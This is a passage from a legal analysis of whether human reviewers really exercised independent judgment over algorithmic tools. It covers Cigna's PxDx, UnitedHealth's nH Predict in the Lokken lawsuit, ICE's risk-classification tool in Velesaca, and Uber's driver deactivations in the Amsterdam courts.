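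It is unclear whether the new doctor deferred to the first refusal, because she may not have read it. The insurer could argue that she applied the coverage policy, as any reviewer must, and that the regulation also calls for plans to treat similar claimants consistently. On this view, the program is no more suspect than a printed rulebook that both doctors use.

The woman could reply that her appeal had no chance of ending differently. The regulation bars a plan from consulting the same medical expert again, presumably because that expert would tend to repeat the earlier opinion, and a program with unchanged inputs will certainly repeat its result. But the regulation refers to an "individual", and a program isn't one. Her argument is stronger if the program makes something like a medical judgment. UnitedHealth's nH Predict, for instance, estimates how long a patient will need care, which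 is closer to an expert's opinion than to a list of approved codes.

She may not need to win that argument. If her appeal includes a record of the bowel disease, the doctor must read it and decide whether it justifies the test. Running the program again wouldn't be enough, because it reads only codes. Cigna says its medical directors can and would overturn a refusal if an appeal showed that the service was medically necessary.

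The difficult case is when a patient sends nothing new because she doesn't know that the diagnosis code was the problem. According to Kessel, Cigna's PxDx letters list the diagnosis codes and the policy it applied, so a careful patient or her doctor could find the mistake. But if neither does, the reviewer can truthfully claim to have considered everything in the appeal and given the first decision no weight. It is unclear from the words "does not afford deference" whether the reviewer must also open the medical file or ask the clinic for it.

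## UnitedHealth's nH Predict: were reviewers bound by a prediction?

UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, uses a program, nH Predict, to estimate how long patients in its Medicare Advantage plans will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Private insurers run these plans under contract with Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Unlike Cigna's PxDx, nH Predict makes a forecast. The forecast may be wrong for any particular patient, so a reviewer needs to be free to depart from it.

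Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate leads a group of patients and families who sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They say its staff had to follow nH Predict's estimates when deciding how long to pay for care.

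### Two accounts of the same job

A UnitedHealth subsidiary called naviHealth reviews the stays. UnitedHealth described two kinds of reviewer in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed health professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve care but can't deny it. Coordinators who can't determine whether care is medically necessary refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and make every denial.

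The coordinators use nH Predict to prepare for the patient's return home, for example by arranging home care. They also use it to help choose when to collect the facility's records and either approve more days or refer the case. According to UnitedHealth Group, the coordinators set these dates using their own clinical judgment, and the medical directors don't rely on nH Predict when they deny care.

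The company says its reviewers apply Medicare's test. A patient must need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, as a practical matter, only a nursing facility can provide. A patient who could have therapy at home fails this test even if she is far from recovered. Because the test concerns her condition, an estimate drawn from other patients can't determine whether she meets it.

The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth told employees not to deviate from nH Predict, and disciplined or dismissed those who did, regardless of what the patient needed. The plaintiffs make the allegation about instructions "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it is true but don't know it first-hand. For the allegation about discipline and dismissals, they cite a November 2023 report by the health news site STAT on what employees had said. UnitedHealth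 Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies these allegations.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the plaintiffs mostly write about "employees" while the company's defence relies on its physicians. The coordinators could have worked under strict targets while the medical directors remained free to decide each case. The question would then be whether pressure on the coordinators, who can't deny care themselves, can still lead to denials.

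### A target of 1 percent

The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep stays within 1 percent of the length nH Predict projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered dates the target to 2023 and attributes it to naviHealth's internal documents. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

The wording in the complaint could refer to each patient's stay or to an average over many patients. If it means each stay, a 1 percent target leaves 0.2 days of leeway on a prediction of 20 days, or just under five hours. A 3 percent target would leave 0.6 days. The 1 percent target allows a full day only when the prediction reaches 100 days, normally the most that Medicare covers. A coordinator who had to meet this target for every patient would have no discretion.

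A target based on an average gives a coordinator more room. Suppose she has 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, for a total of 1,000 days, and the target allows up to 1,010. She can keep one patient for an extra ten days if the others leave on time, or for longer if some of them leave early. She can respond to individual needs, but extra days for one patient leave fewer for the others.

The number of patients in the average also matters. Suppose nH Predict is right on average but individual stays vary around its estimates with a standard deviation of seven days. The average for 50 patients would then fall within 1 percent of the prediction by chance only about one time in six. To meet the target regularly, the coordinator would have to influence when patients left. An average over 10,000 patients would almost always fall within the limit without that influence. A target that is a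 harmless check on the program's accuracy across the company could therefore amount to an instruction to follow the program when applied to one employee.

If UnitedHealth did apply the target to individual coordinators, it would resemble the pressure on reversal rates that worried the court in Nash v. Bowen, because coordinators could bring stays closer to the prediction only by making them shorter or longer.

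### When the program sets only the review date

UnitedHealth could answer that none of this affects the denials, because coordinators at most use nH Predict to decide when to review a case. Someone has to choose a date, and it is sensible to review patients around the time similar patients went home. Federal payment rules already require nursing facilities to assess each patient by the eighth day and at later points.

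A patient can lose coverage only when somebody reviews her stay. If two women have the same injury and recover at the same speed, but nH Predict predicts a stay of 14 days for one and 28 for the other, the first could lose her coverage two weeks before anyone considers ending the second woman's.

This would do no harm if reviewers never made mistakes, because the first woman would pass her review and stay. Suppose, though, that each review wrongly ends coverage for 5 percent of the patients who still qualify. A patient's chance of losing care she needs is then 5 percent with one review and about 19 percent with four, if the mistakes are independent. A prediction that is too short can therefore cause patients to lose care by exposing them to more reviews, even if no physician ever sees the prediction.

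The coordinator's decision to refer a case probably has a larger effect. She can approve more days on her own, and then no medical director considers denying them. There are about sixteen coordinators for every medical director, so the physicians depend on which cases the coordinators send them. Under a strict target, approving days beyond the prediction would count against her, while referring the case would let a physician end the stay. Even if physicians judged every referred case honestly, patients who stayed longer than predicted would still face a risk of denial that other patients did not.

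This would undo much of the benefit of a sensible rule. If coordinators can only approve care, the less qualified reviewers can only make mistakes in the patient's favour. A target gives them a reason to withhold approval when a patient needs more time than nH Predict expected.

UnitedHealth's account is still a serious defence. If medical directors often approve more days for patients who have stayed past the predicted end date, the prediction doesn't bind the directors. The records should show how often this happens.

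### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the lawsuit because the federal Medicare Act overrides many state-law claims against Medicare Advantage insurers. The dismissed claims included those under state laws on unfair insurance practices and unfair competition, according to the law firm AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. UnitedHealth Group interprets the ruling to mean that most of the claims would have required the court to decide whether patients were entitled to more care or whether the clinical decisions were reasonable.

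Two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. The plan document, the Evidence of Coverage (EOC), stated that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. Tunheim thought a court could decide whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered. On 2 June 2025, he refused UnitedHealth permission to seek reconsideration but clarified that the contract claims "are limited to breaches of EOC terms".

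The plaintiffs therefore depend on a promise about who decides, as the remaining plaintiffs in the Cigna case partly do. UnitedHealth's promise may be easier to keep than Cigna's, because care coordinators are clinical staff. The company could argue that nurses and physicians made every decision, even if they gave a prediction great weight. The judge in the Cigna case rejected a similar argument about a physician who merely approves an algorithm's result, but his reasoning doesn't bind the court in Minnesota.

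The promise also falls short of independent review. A coordinator might read the whole file, think the patient probably needs another week, and still refer the case to a physician because she is worried about her target. Her review would not be independent, because her employer pressed her to follow the prediction, but a clinical employee would have considered the case and a physician would have decided it. The plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that the promise that clinical staff will "make decisions" means they will be free to decide for themselves. That is a natural reading, since the promise would otherwise give patients little protection, but Tunheim hasn't ruled on it.

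In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs use an unusual measure of damages for the alleged breach. They say they overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review of claims that UnitedHealth had promised. If the court accepts this theory, a patient might not need to prove that a reviewer who wasn't bound by the prediction would have approved her care, which is often the hardest thing to prove. As an alternative, the plaintiffs claim losses from the breach itself.

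UnitedHealth responded by asking to add a defence to its answer, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price a company has filed with a regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to the federal agency that runs Medicare. The plaintiffs argued that UnitedHealth raised the defence too late. They also pointed to an earlier case in which the same court refused to apply the doctrine to a practice a company had not disclosed to the regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) shows that Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the amendment on 1 September. UnitedHealth filed its amended answer three days later.

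In that answer, UnitedHealth Group repeated its denials and opposed letting the case proceed as a class action, which the court had not yet approved. Georgetown Law's case tracker lists a scheduling order of 18 September 2026 as the most recent filing. No court has ruled on whether staff had to follow nH Predict or whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky. In the *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), JoAnne Barrows and four other people allege that Humana used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care to elderly patients. If both companies used the tool, comparing their targets and denial rates could help separate the effect of the tool from the effect of how each company managed its staff.

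### The evidence the court ordered

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in making denials, but Elkins refused to divide the case that way. On 9 March 2026, she decided which company records the plaintiffs could have (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must provide | What it may withhold |
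|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Policies on nursing-facility claims, staff training, and documents discussing nH Predict | Material on general medical standards, and on types of hospital where it does not use nH Predict |
| Design | The aims and expected benefits of nH Predict, and the names of the people who developed it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on handling post-acute claims and on projected savings from them | The general value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
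| Investigations | Material on government investigations of nH Predict or AI in post-acute decisions | Material on internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
| Incentives and discipline | Records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Records of its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and the members' names | Nothing |
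| People involved | Names of staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients, and of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Names of staff for the rest of the proposed class |

At this stage, evidence only has to be relevant and worth the trouble of producing, so the order doesn't mean that Elkins believed the allegations, and some of the evidence may never reach a trial. The order is still a useful list of places to look for pressure on reviewers, because it covers what managers told staff, what they rewarded and what they expected the program to achieve. A claimant with this material depends less on asking reviewers what they were thinking, which was very difficult in the Accardi litigation.

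Incentive records are probably the most valuable item. UnitedHealth had produced some for medical directors, but the plaintiffs said those records omitted performance measures for employees who dealt directly with patients and facilities. Elkins called the records on coordinators "directly relevant". This was the right decision, because a target for coordinators could influence which patients lost coverage even if no medical director had one. The records may also show whether the 1 percent target existed, and whether it applied to individual stays or averages.

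Elkins also let the plaintiffs seek documents from before July 2019, over UnitedHealth's objection that they could show nothing about a tool it had not yet adopted. Elkins replied that changes in training, incentives, discipline and denials when the company adopted nH Predict could be circumstantial evidence of a breach. If managers began disciplining staff for long stays only after the company adopted the tool, it would be harder to describe the tool as a planning aid.

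A comparison over time also has problems. naviHealth took over the reviews for UnitedHealth in July 2019, so the reviewers changed at the same time as the tool. UnitedHealth's parent company bought naviHealth in May 2020, early in the pandemic. If denials rose only after the purchase, new management might explain the rise better than the tool, which the coordinators had already used for ten months.

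The same caution applies to a US Senate subcommittee's October 2024 report. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's summary, the subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But post-acute care includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, and Elkins accepted evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. The finding gives a court good reason to ask for UnitedHealth's records, but it doesn't show how many of the additional denials came from nH Predict.

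The refusal to order the source code weakens the plaintiffs' case less than it might seem. Code can show how nH Predict arrived at 20 days for a patient, but not whether a coordinator felt free to approve a longer stay. The code and data would matter more if the plaintiffs argued that the predictions are systematically too short. Even without them, the plaintiffs could learn a good deal by comparing the predictions with the lengths of stay that patients' own doctors thought necessary.

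Records of individual cases would be better evidence on whether the predictions bound the reviewers. A cluster of denials around the predicted date would not be enough, because coordinators use nH Predict to schedule reviews and denials happen at reviews. The plaintiffs should compare patients who were in similar condition when reviewed but had different predictions. If patients past their predicted date lost coverage much more often than equally ill patients who had not reached theirs, the prediction probably influenced the decision itself. The names of the staff involved in 300 cases are a start, but this comparison also needs the medical records, the predictions and the cases in which reviewers approved more days.

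### The "90% error rate"

The plaintiffs say nH Predict has a "90% error rate". They base the figure on their allegation that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed when patients appeal internally or go before a federal administrative law judge. UnitedHealth Group objected that the figure seemed to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market.

Even if the figure is right for UnitedHealth, it is the reversal rate only for denials that patients appealed. The plaintiffs say only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. On their numbers, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The error rate among those could be much lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It could also be high, if the sickest patients are the least able to appeal.

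The 0.2 percent figure is doubtful too. The plaintiffs took it from a study of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, a different kind of coverage. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), reports a much higher figure for requests to enter a nursing facility. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers made in June 2024, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

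These numbers give a rough range for the real error rate. Out of 1,000 denials, there would be 180 appeals and 171 reversals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 percent of all denials were wrong. If all 820 denials that nobody appealed were also wrong, the rate would be 99 percent. The true rate could be almost anywhere in this range, or below it if insurers reversed some denials only because they received new medical records. Still, 17 percent would be a high error rate for decisions about whether someone can enter a nursing facility.

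The inspector general's figures are also weak evidence about nH Predict. HHS OIG found that naviHealth denied 14 percent of requests, compared with 11 percent at insurers that handled requests themselves, and that insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials that were appealed. But according to UnitedHealth, its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year earlier. Insurers also reversed a high share of other appealed denials, roughly 92 percent if patients appealed them about as often as naviHealth's.

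The figures may be better evidence about the appeals. A reviewer who followed the first decision could not reverse 95 percent of the cases she saw. High reversal rates therefore suggest that the second review was real and the first was poor, although some appeals may have succeeded because of new evidence. The rates don't show whether the first reviewers were under pressure or were instead rushed, badly trained or missing records.

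### Who looks again

Under a Medicare regulation, 42 CFR 422.590, someone who was not involved in the first decision must carry out the insurer's reconsideration. If the insurer denied care as medically unnecessary, that person must be a physician with suitable expertise.

This requirement is weaker than the no-deference rule for employee benefit claims because it calls for a different reviewer but doesn't specify how much weight she may give the original denial. Neither rule addresses whether she may consult the same program again. The reversal rates suggest that insurers' reviewers can be quite willing to disagree without an express ban on deference, but a patient whose reviewer did defer would have a less obvious rule to rely on.

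Patients whose coverage ends during a stay can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, a body outside the insurer that can restore their coverage. It isn't subject to naviHealth's targets, so it is better protected from the pressure the plaintiffs describe. If the first appeal fails, the same organization hears a second, and after that the patient can go to an administrative law judge.

A patient who wins an independent appeal may still get only a short reprieve. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that when patients won, UnitedHealth immediately asked for updated medical records so that it could start the process again. UnitedHealth denies this. The company does need to check whether someone who qualified last week still qualifies, but if a new review can follow each successful appeal within days, a patient may have to win appeal after appeal to stay in the facility.

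## Immigration detention in New York: evidence from release rates

Lawyers challenging immigration detention in New York had the government's records before they sued, while the patients suing UnitedHealth still need the company's records to show whether its staff could disagree with a program. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had requested the records from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under the Freedom of Information Act, and had to take the agency to court to get them, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. They covered more than six years of decisions by ICE's New York office on whether the people it arrested would stay in detention during their deportation cases.

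### The tool and the officer

Since January 2013, ICE has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help with detention decisions. It combines criminal and immigration records with the person's answers in an interview, then rates the person's risk of endangering the public and risk of missing hearings as low, medium or high. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), an analysis sharply critical of ICE, lists the four recommendations the program could originally make: detention without bond, detention with the option of release on a bond of a stated amount, release, or leaving the decision to a supervisor.

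ICE removed two of the tool's possible recommendations. In February 2015, under President Obama, the tool stopped recommending bond. In June 2017, under President Trump, it stopped recommending release, even for people it rated low on both risks. It could still refer a case to a supervisor, but the only recommendation it could make was detention without bond.

The change left officers' formal powers the same but affected which officers had to give reasons. An officer says whether she agrees with the tool's recommendation and gives reasons if she doesn't, and a supervisor then makes the final decision. Before June 2017, an officer who wanted to detain someone despite a recommendation to release had to explain why. Afterwards the tool no longer recommended release, so officers never had to give that explanation, but they still had to justify releasing someone against the tool's advice.

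Supervisors were rejecting the tool's recommendations to release people before ICE altered it, which suggests that officers were not simply following the altered tool. Koulish and Evans found that supervisors overrode about 15 percent of recommendations for people rated a low risk to the public in February 2017, and almost 40 percent in May. The rate dropped quickly in June, when ICE stopped the tool from recommending release.

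Koulish and Evans think the overrides helped cause the change, because ICE judged the tool partly by how often its staff disagreed with it. The dates also fit another explanation, that the supervisors and the tool's designers were both following the Secretary of Homeland Security, who had told officers in February 2017 to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of risk. Either way, the later agreement between staff and tool is poor evidence that the staff were deferring to it.

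### Velesaca v. Wolf

ICE arrested Jose Velesaca, an Ecuadorian living in New York with his family, on 30 January 2020 and refused him bond. He sued the following month on behalf of everyone in his position, and a second detainee, Abraham Uzategui, joined him. They claimed that ICE's New York office had followed an unannounced "No-Release Policy" since mid-2017.

Under the law they relied on, the government "may" detain people in their position or release them on bond or other conditions. The US Supreme Court had read similar wording in immigration law to require "some level of individualized determination", but had also let officials use reasonable presumptions and general rules. ICE's regulations allow an officer to release a person who is not dangerous and will attend hearings. The person arrested must satisfy the officer on both points, so a high detention rate is not unlawful in itself.

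The plaintiffs also relied on the principle that an agency must follow its own regulations, known in American law as the Accardi doctrine after a 1954 ruling. The government denied having a no-release policy and did not claim that such a policy would be lawful. In *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), Judge Alvin Hellerstein therefore treated the dispute as depending on the narrow factual question of whether the policy existed.

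William Joyce, the deputy director of the New York office, swore that officers considered each person's circumstances and refused release to most people for good reasons. Of 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 involved someone with a conviction or pending criminal charges, and people released from detention around the country were increasingly missing their hearings.

The plaintiffs relied on an analysis by David Hausman, then a doctoral student in political science at Stanford, that compared the office's final decisions before and after 6 June 2017. Their lawyers had filed it on the day the case began, almost four weeks before Joyce's statement.

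| People and period | Cases | ICE released | ICE set a bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 13,532 | 2,227 (16%) | 1,719 (13%) |
| Everyone, 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | about 6,900 | 109 (under 2%) | 4 (under 0.1%) |
| Rated low on both risks, January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 874 | 348 (40%) | 61 (7%) |
| Rated low on both risks, 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) |

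The share of low-risk people whom ICE released or offered bond fell from about 47 percent to just under 4 percent. The complaint described a slightly different drop, from nearly half in 2013 and 2014 to around 2 percent after mid-2017. The two figures for the later period differ by only about six people.

### Why the figures prevailed

The judge held that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". His main reason was that Joyce had explained why the release rate was low but not why it had fallen. If 85 percent of the people arrested in 2019 had a criminal record or pending charges, that might justify detaining most of them. But the government did not claim that the share had been much smaller in 2013, and the evidence showed that ICE was arresting more people with no criminal background. The point about missed hearings also did not explain the fall, and it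 concerned the whole country rather than New York.

The government also argued that the tool was passing more cases to supervisors and that ICE staff were departing from its recommendations more often. Hellerstein replied that neither trend explained why refusals had risen so steeply. The overrides in the spring of 2017 support him. Frequent overrides show that reviewers are not just accepting a program's output, but supervisors who mainly override recommendations to release people could still be following a blanket policy of detention.

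Hausman's strongest evidence is the figures for low-risk people. A change in the kinds of people ICE arrested could explain a fall in the overall release rate, but it can't easily explain why the office stopped releasing people its own tool rated as low risk. ICE revised the tool's scoring during these years, but according to Koulish and Evans, the revisions made a low rating harder to get. People rated low risk after 2017 should therefore have been at least as safe to release as those rated low risk earlier.

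The office still released or set a bond for 113 people in the later period, so the policy was not absolute. The judge said only that a no-release policy had "substantially" been put into effect, and cited earlier cases in which courts had inferred a policy from an agency's conduct. In one, the Federal Communications Commission had used a schedule of fines in over 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight. In another, two ICE offices had refused every application for parole over eight months.

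Joseph Accardi lost in 1955 because he had no solid evidence to counter the officials' denials. In New York, ICE's own figures contradicted Joyce, so the plaintiffs didn't need to question officers about how they had reached their decisions, which American courts rarely allow. They also had less to prove than Accardi because they were seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that required them to show only that they would probably win. The judge thought they would have met a stricter test too.

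The plaintiffs lost one claim, in which they sought an order requiring officers to consider detainees' disabilities. Joyce said officers did consider them, and the plaintiffs had no data suggesting otherwise. The judge rejected Joyce's statement on release, which the figures contradicted, but he had no such evidence on disability and refused the order. He added that no law required officers to give disability a particular weight.

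### An earlier fall

Hausman's cut-off of June 2017 misses an earlier rise in detention. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE's New York office detained 60 percent of people eligible for release without bond in 2014. The share rose to 92 percent in 2015, after ICE removed the bond recommendation, then to 94 percent in 2016 and 98 percent by 2018. Most of the increase therefore came before Trump took office.

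The 2017 change affected low-risk people more. Before February 2015, the office released 50 to 70 percent of people rated low on both risks. That share fell to 30 to 40 percent in 2015, and to less than 5 percent under Trump.

The judge said he did not have to determine exactly when practice had changed, because the size of the change was plain. That is a fair answer to whether a policy existed, but the date also determined what the plaintiffs won. His order of 31 March 2020 barred the New York office from using practices "more stringent or more onerous" than those it had used before 6 June 2017. It did not require ICE to release anyone, and ICE could have complied by returning to its practices of 2016, when it was already detaining nearly everyone. An order restoring the bond practices of 2013 and 2014 would have needed an earlier date.

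### Immigration judges as a comparison

A person whom ICE refuses to release can ask an immigration judge, who doesn't work for ICE, for release on bond. The complaint alleged that judges granted bond to about 40 percent of people at these hearings. Compared with ICE's release rate of under 2 percent, that figure seems to show that officers were refusing many people who qualified. Hellerstein mentioned it when he summarised the complaint but did not rely on it.

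Part of the gap may come from differences in evidence. ICE must make its first decision within 48 hours, using its records and an interview. The immigration judge decides weeks later, and by then the detainee may have found a lawyer and gathered documents about her family, work and home. The judge can therefore be right to release her even if the ICE officer's refusal was reasonable on the evidence then available.

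The people who get hearings are also a selected group. Some detainees accept deportation before a hearing, and others may not ask for bond because their lawyers think they would lose. These detainees probably have weaker cases on average. But if only one detainee in five had a bond hearing and none of the others deserved release, immigration judges would still have released 8 percent of all detainees, at least four times ICE's rate. Selection alone would explain the gap only if no more than about one in twenty had a hearing. The 40 percent figure is therefore a misleading estimate of how many people ICE should have released, but selection probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

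Tracking how often immigration judges granted bond over time would be more informative. If ICE stopped releasing people who qualified for release in June 2017, more of them would have gone before immigration judges, and the share of hearings ending in bond should have risen. If that share stayed the same, this would be some evidence for the government. Limiting the comparison to people the tool rated as low risk would make it better still, because a change in the mix of detainees would matter less.

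In Velesaca's own case, an unfair process may have reached a defensible result. An immigration judge refused him bond on 4 March 2020 because of his history of drunk driving. But by then he had been detained for almost five weeks and, if his claim was right, nobody had really considered whether he in particular should be. The government argued that detainees could always seek a hearing, but the court replied that a later hearing would not repair the harm of being locked up while waiting for it.

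### The settlement and the second finding

The government appealed the injunction in July 2020 and withdrew the appeal in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. By December the plaintiffs were asking the court to enforce the injunction. An ICE official had testified that the New York office had changed none of its substantive custody policies or practices in response to the order, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, which gives the plaintiffs' account. ICE was also still using the 2017 version of the tool.

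The two sides settled in March 2022. ICE agreed to consider release in every case, to have officers complete a written assessment of each person, and to train officers on the settlement's terms (The Bronx Defenders, *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*, 2022). The plaintiffs' lawyers, who included The Bronx Defenders, would receive regular reports.

These measures made little visible difference. Newsday reported that from March 2022 to February 2025, the office released people in 0.8 percent of cases and set a bond in 0.4 percent. Together, these rates are slightly lower than those that persuaded the judge in 2020. Joe Biden was president for most of this period, so the practice continued after the administration that began it had left office.

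The plaintiffs went back to court in March 2025. They said the office had released one person and offered no one bond between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect*. On 7 August 2025 the same judge ordered ICE to comply with the settlement and work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, City Limits reported. He wrote that the office "has not changed its policies or practices in any measurable way". He also extended the three-year monitoring period by a day for each day ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

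The newer figures are harder to interpret than Hausman's. If one release left a detention rate of 99.8 percent, there were only about 500 cases in fourteen months, or fewer than 50 a month, compared with about 250 a month in Hausman's later period. If the two counts cover the same kind of case, ICE was arresting far fewer people, and it may have been concentrating on those with serious criminal records. Under the settlement, officers were supposed to consider release, but they could have considered it and still refused almost everyone in such a group. A breakdown by risk rating would help to show whether they considered it. The plaintiffs alleged that ICE detained even people who were unlikely to flee.

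The government has also tried to remove the officers' discretion. In July 2025 ICE said the law requires it to detain anyone who entered the country illegally, however long ago. The Second Circuit rejected this reading on 28 April 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Panel of Judges Rejects Trump's Immigration Detention Policy*, 2026), but two other federal appeals courts had accepted it (CBS News, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*). If the government's reading prevailed, the settlement would protect far fewer people. Officers would have no discretion left for the Accardi rule to protect, and ICE would no longer need a hidden policy.

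### How far the ruling reaches

In Velesaca, the judge ruled against ICE's blanket policy of refusing release, which the altered tool served, and not against decisions by algorithm. The plaintiffs would have had the same complaint if officers had refused everyone without the tool. The injunction did not forbid ICE to use a risk tool, and it returned the office to earlier practices that included one. The government had stressed that a supervisor made each final decision after using the tool. The judge did not object to that arrangement, but he did not believe that supervisors were deciding each case individually.

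The ruling was also preliminary, and the case settled before a trial could test Hausman's analysis. Other claimants may find this approach hard to repeat. The plaintiffs had the agency's own data, a sharp change in its decisions, and an opponent that accepted its duty to consider each person. Someone challenging an office that has used the same program and refused nearly everyone from the start would have no earlier release rate to compare with the current one.

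## Uber's driver deactivations: who must prove a real review

The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam knew it had closed their accounts for fraud, but not how its staff had reached that conclusion. They had no evidence comparable to the detention figures from New York. They lost in 2021 but mostly won on appeal in 2023, largely because the appeal court expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done.

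Uber accused the drivers of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or of manipulating the app to spot expensive rides before accepting them. It denied that a computer had made the decisions. In *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, the lawyer van Helden (2021) describes the process Uber set out. Software flags drivers who show signs of fraud. A specialist team then investigates, using internal protocols and its own experience to confirm or rule out fraud. Uber closes the account only if two team members agree.

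In theory, Uber's review is far better than the one Cigna's patients allege. Uber's staff are supposed to investigate, and nobody claimed to have found an instruction telling them to follow the software.

### One account, two courts

On 11 March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention". It rejected the claim that Uber had made the decisions solely by automated means, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids. The case concerned four drivers, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

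The court had not tested whether the team worked as Uber said. Under Dutch civil procedure, a court treats one side's statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out that the drivers had not contested Uber's explanation. The ruling therefore supports only the conclusion that a decision isn't solely automated if two people really investigate and agree on it. Gellert and colleagues thought the case was clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions, but that is right only if the team did more than confirm what the software had flagged.

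The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was less willing to accept Uber's claim that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case manually. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held on 4 April 2023 that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and had based its final decision on that conversation.

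Uber's description also did not establish that the reviewers had the competence and authority the European guidelines require. Metikoš (2023) recalls this requirement in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, his note on the ruling. A company therefore needs to show what training its reviewers have and whether they can clear a driver whom the software has flagged. The name of a team and the city where it works show neither. Records from the drivers' files would have been stronger evidence still, if they showed what each employee opened and checked, and why she concluded that the driver had cheated.

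Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) summarises the ruling as a finding that the reviews were only symbolic. This slightly overstates the ruling. The Kraków team may have investigated every case carefully, but Uber lost because it didn't prove that they had.

The drivers did not win back their accounts, but the court ordered Uber to explain which factors it had considered and roughly how much weight each carried, although it refused one driver's request. It rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything, because Uber could give a partial explanation without revealing them. Eurofound reported that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

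### The default judgment

A separate Amsterdam case from the same period is easy to confuse with these. On 24 February 2021, the district court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers within a week or pay €5,000 for each day of delay, and to pay the drivers over €100,000 in compensation. Uber lost by default because it had not appeared in court, according to Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing*.

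In February the court accepted the drivers' account because Uber didn't contest it, and about two weeks later it accepted Uber's account because other drivers didn't contest that. We therefore can't learn much from either judgment about what happened in Kraków. The February judgment became public on 14 April, a month after the ruling in Uber's favour, so the court could appear to have changed its mind. *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process* (Butler, 2021) described the dismissals as automated in its headline. The order also annulled Uber's "automated decisions", as quoted in *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021), but the court made it without hearing Uber's side.

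### Who should have to prove it

According to Pitane Blue, unions supporting the drivers objected that the 2021 judgment put too much of the burden of proof on workers. Under Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party who relies on a fact normally has to prove it, but a court can divide the burden differently if fairness requires it. In slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden law professor wondered whether the appeal court had partly reversed the burden.

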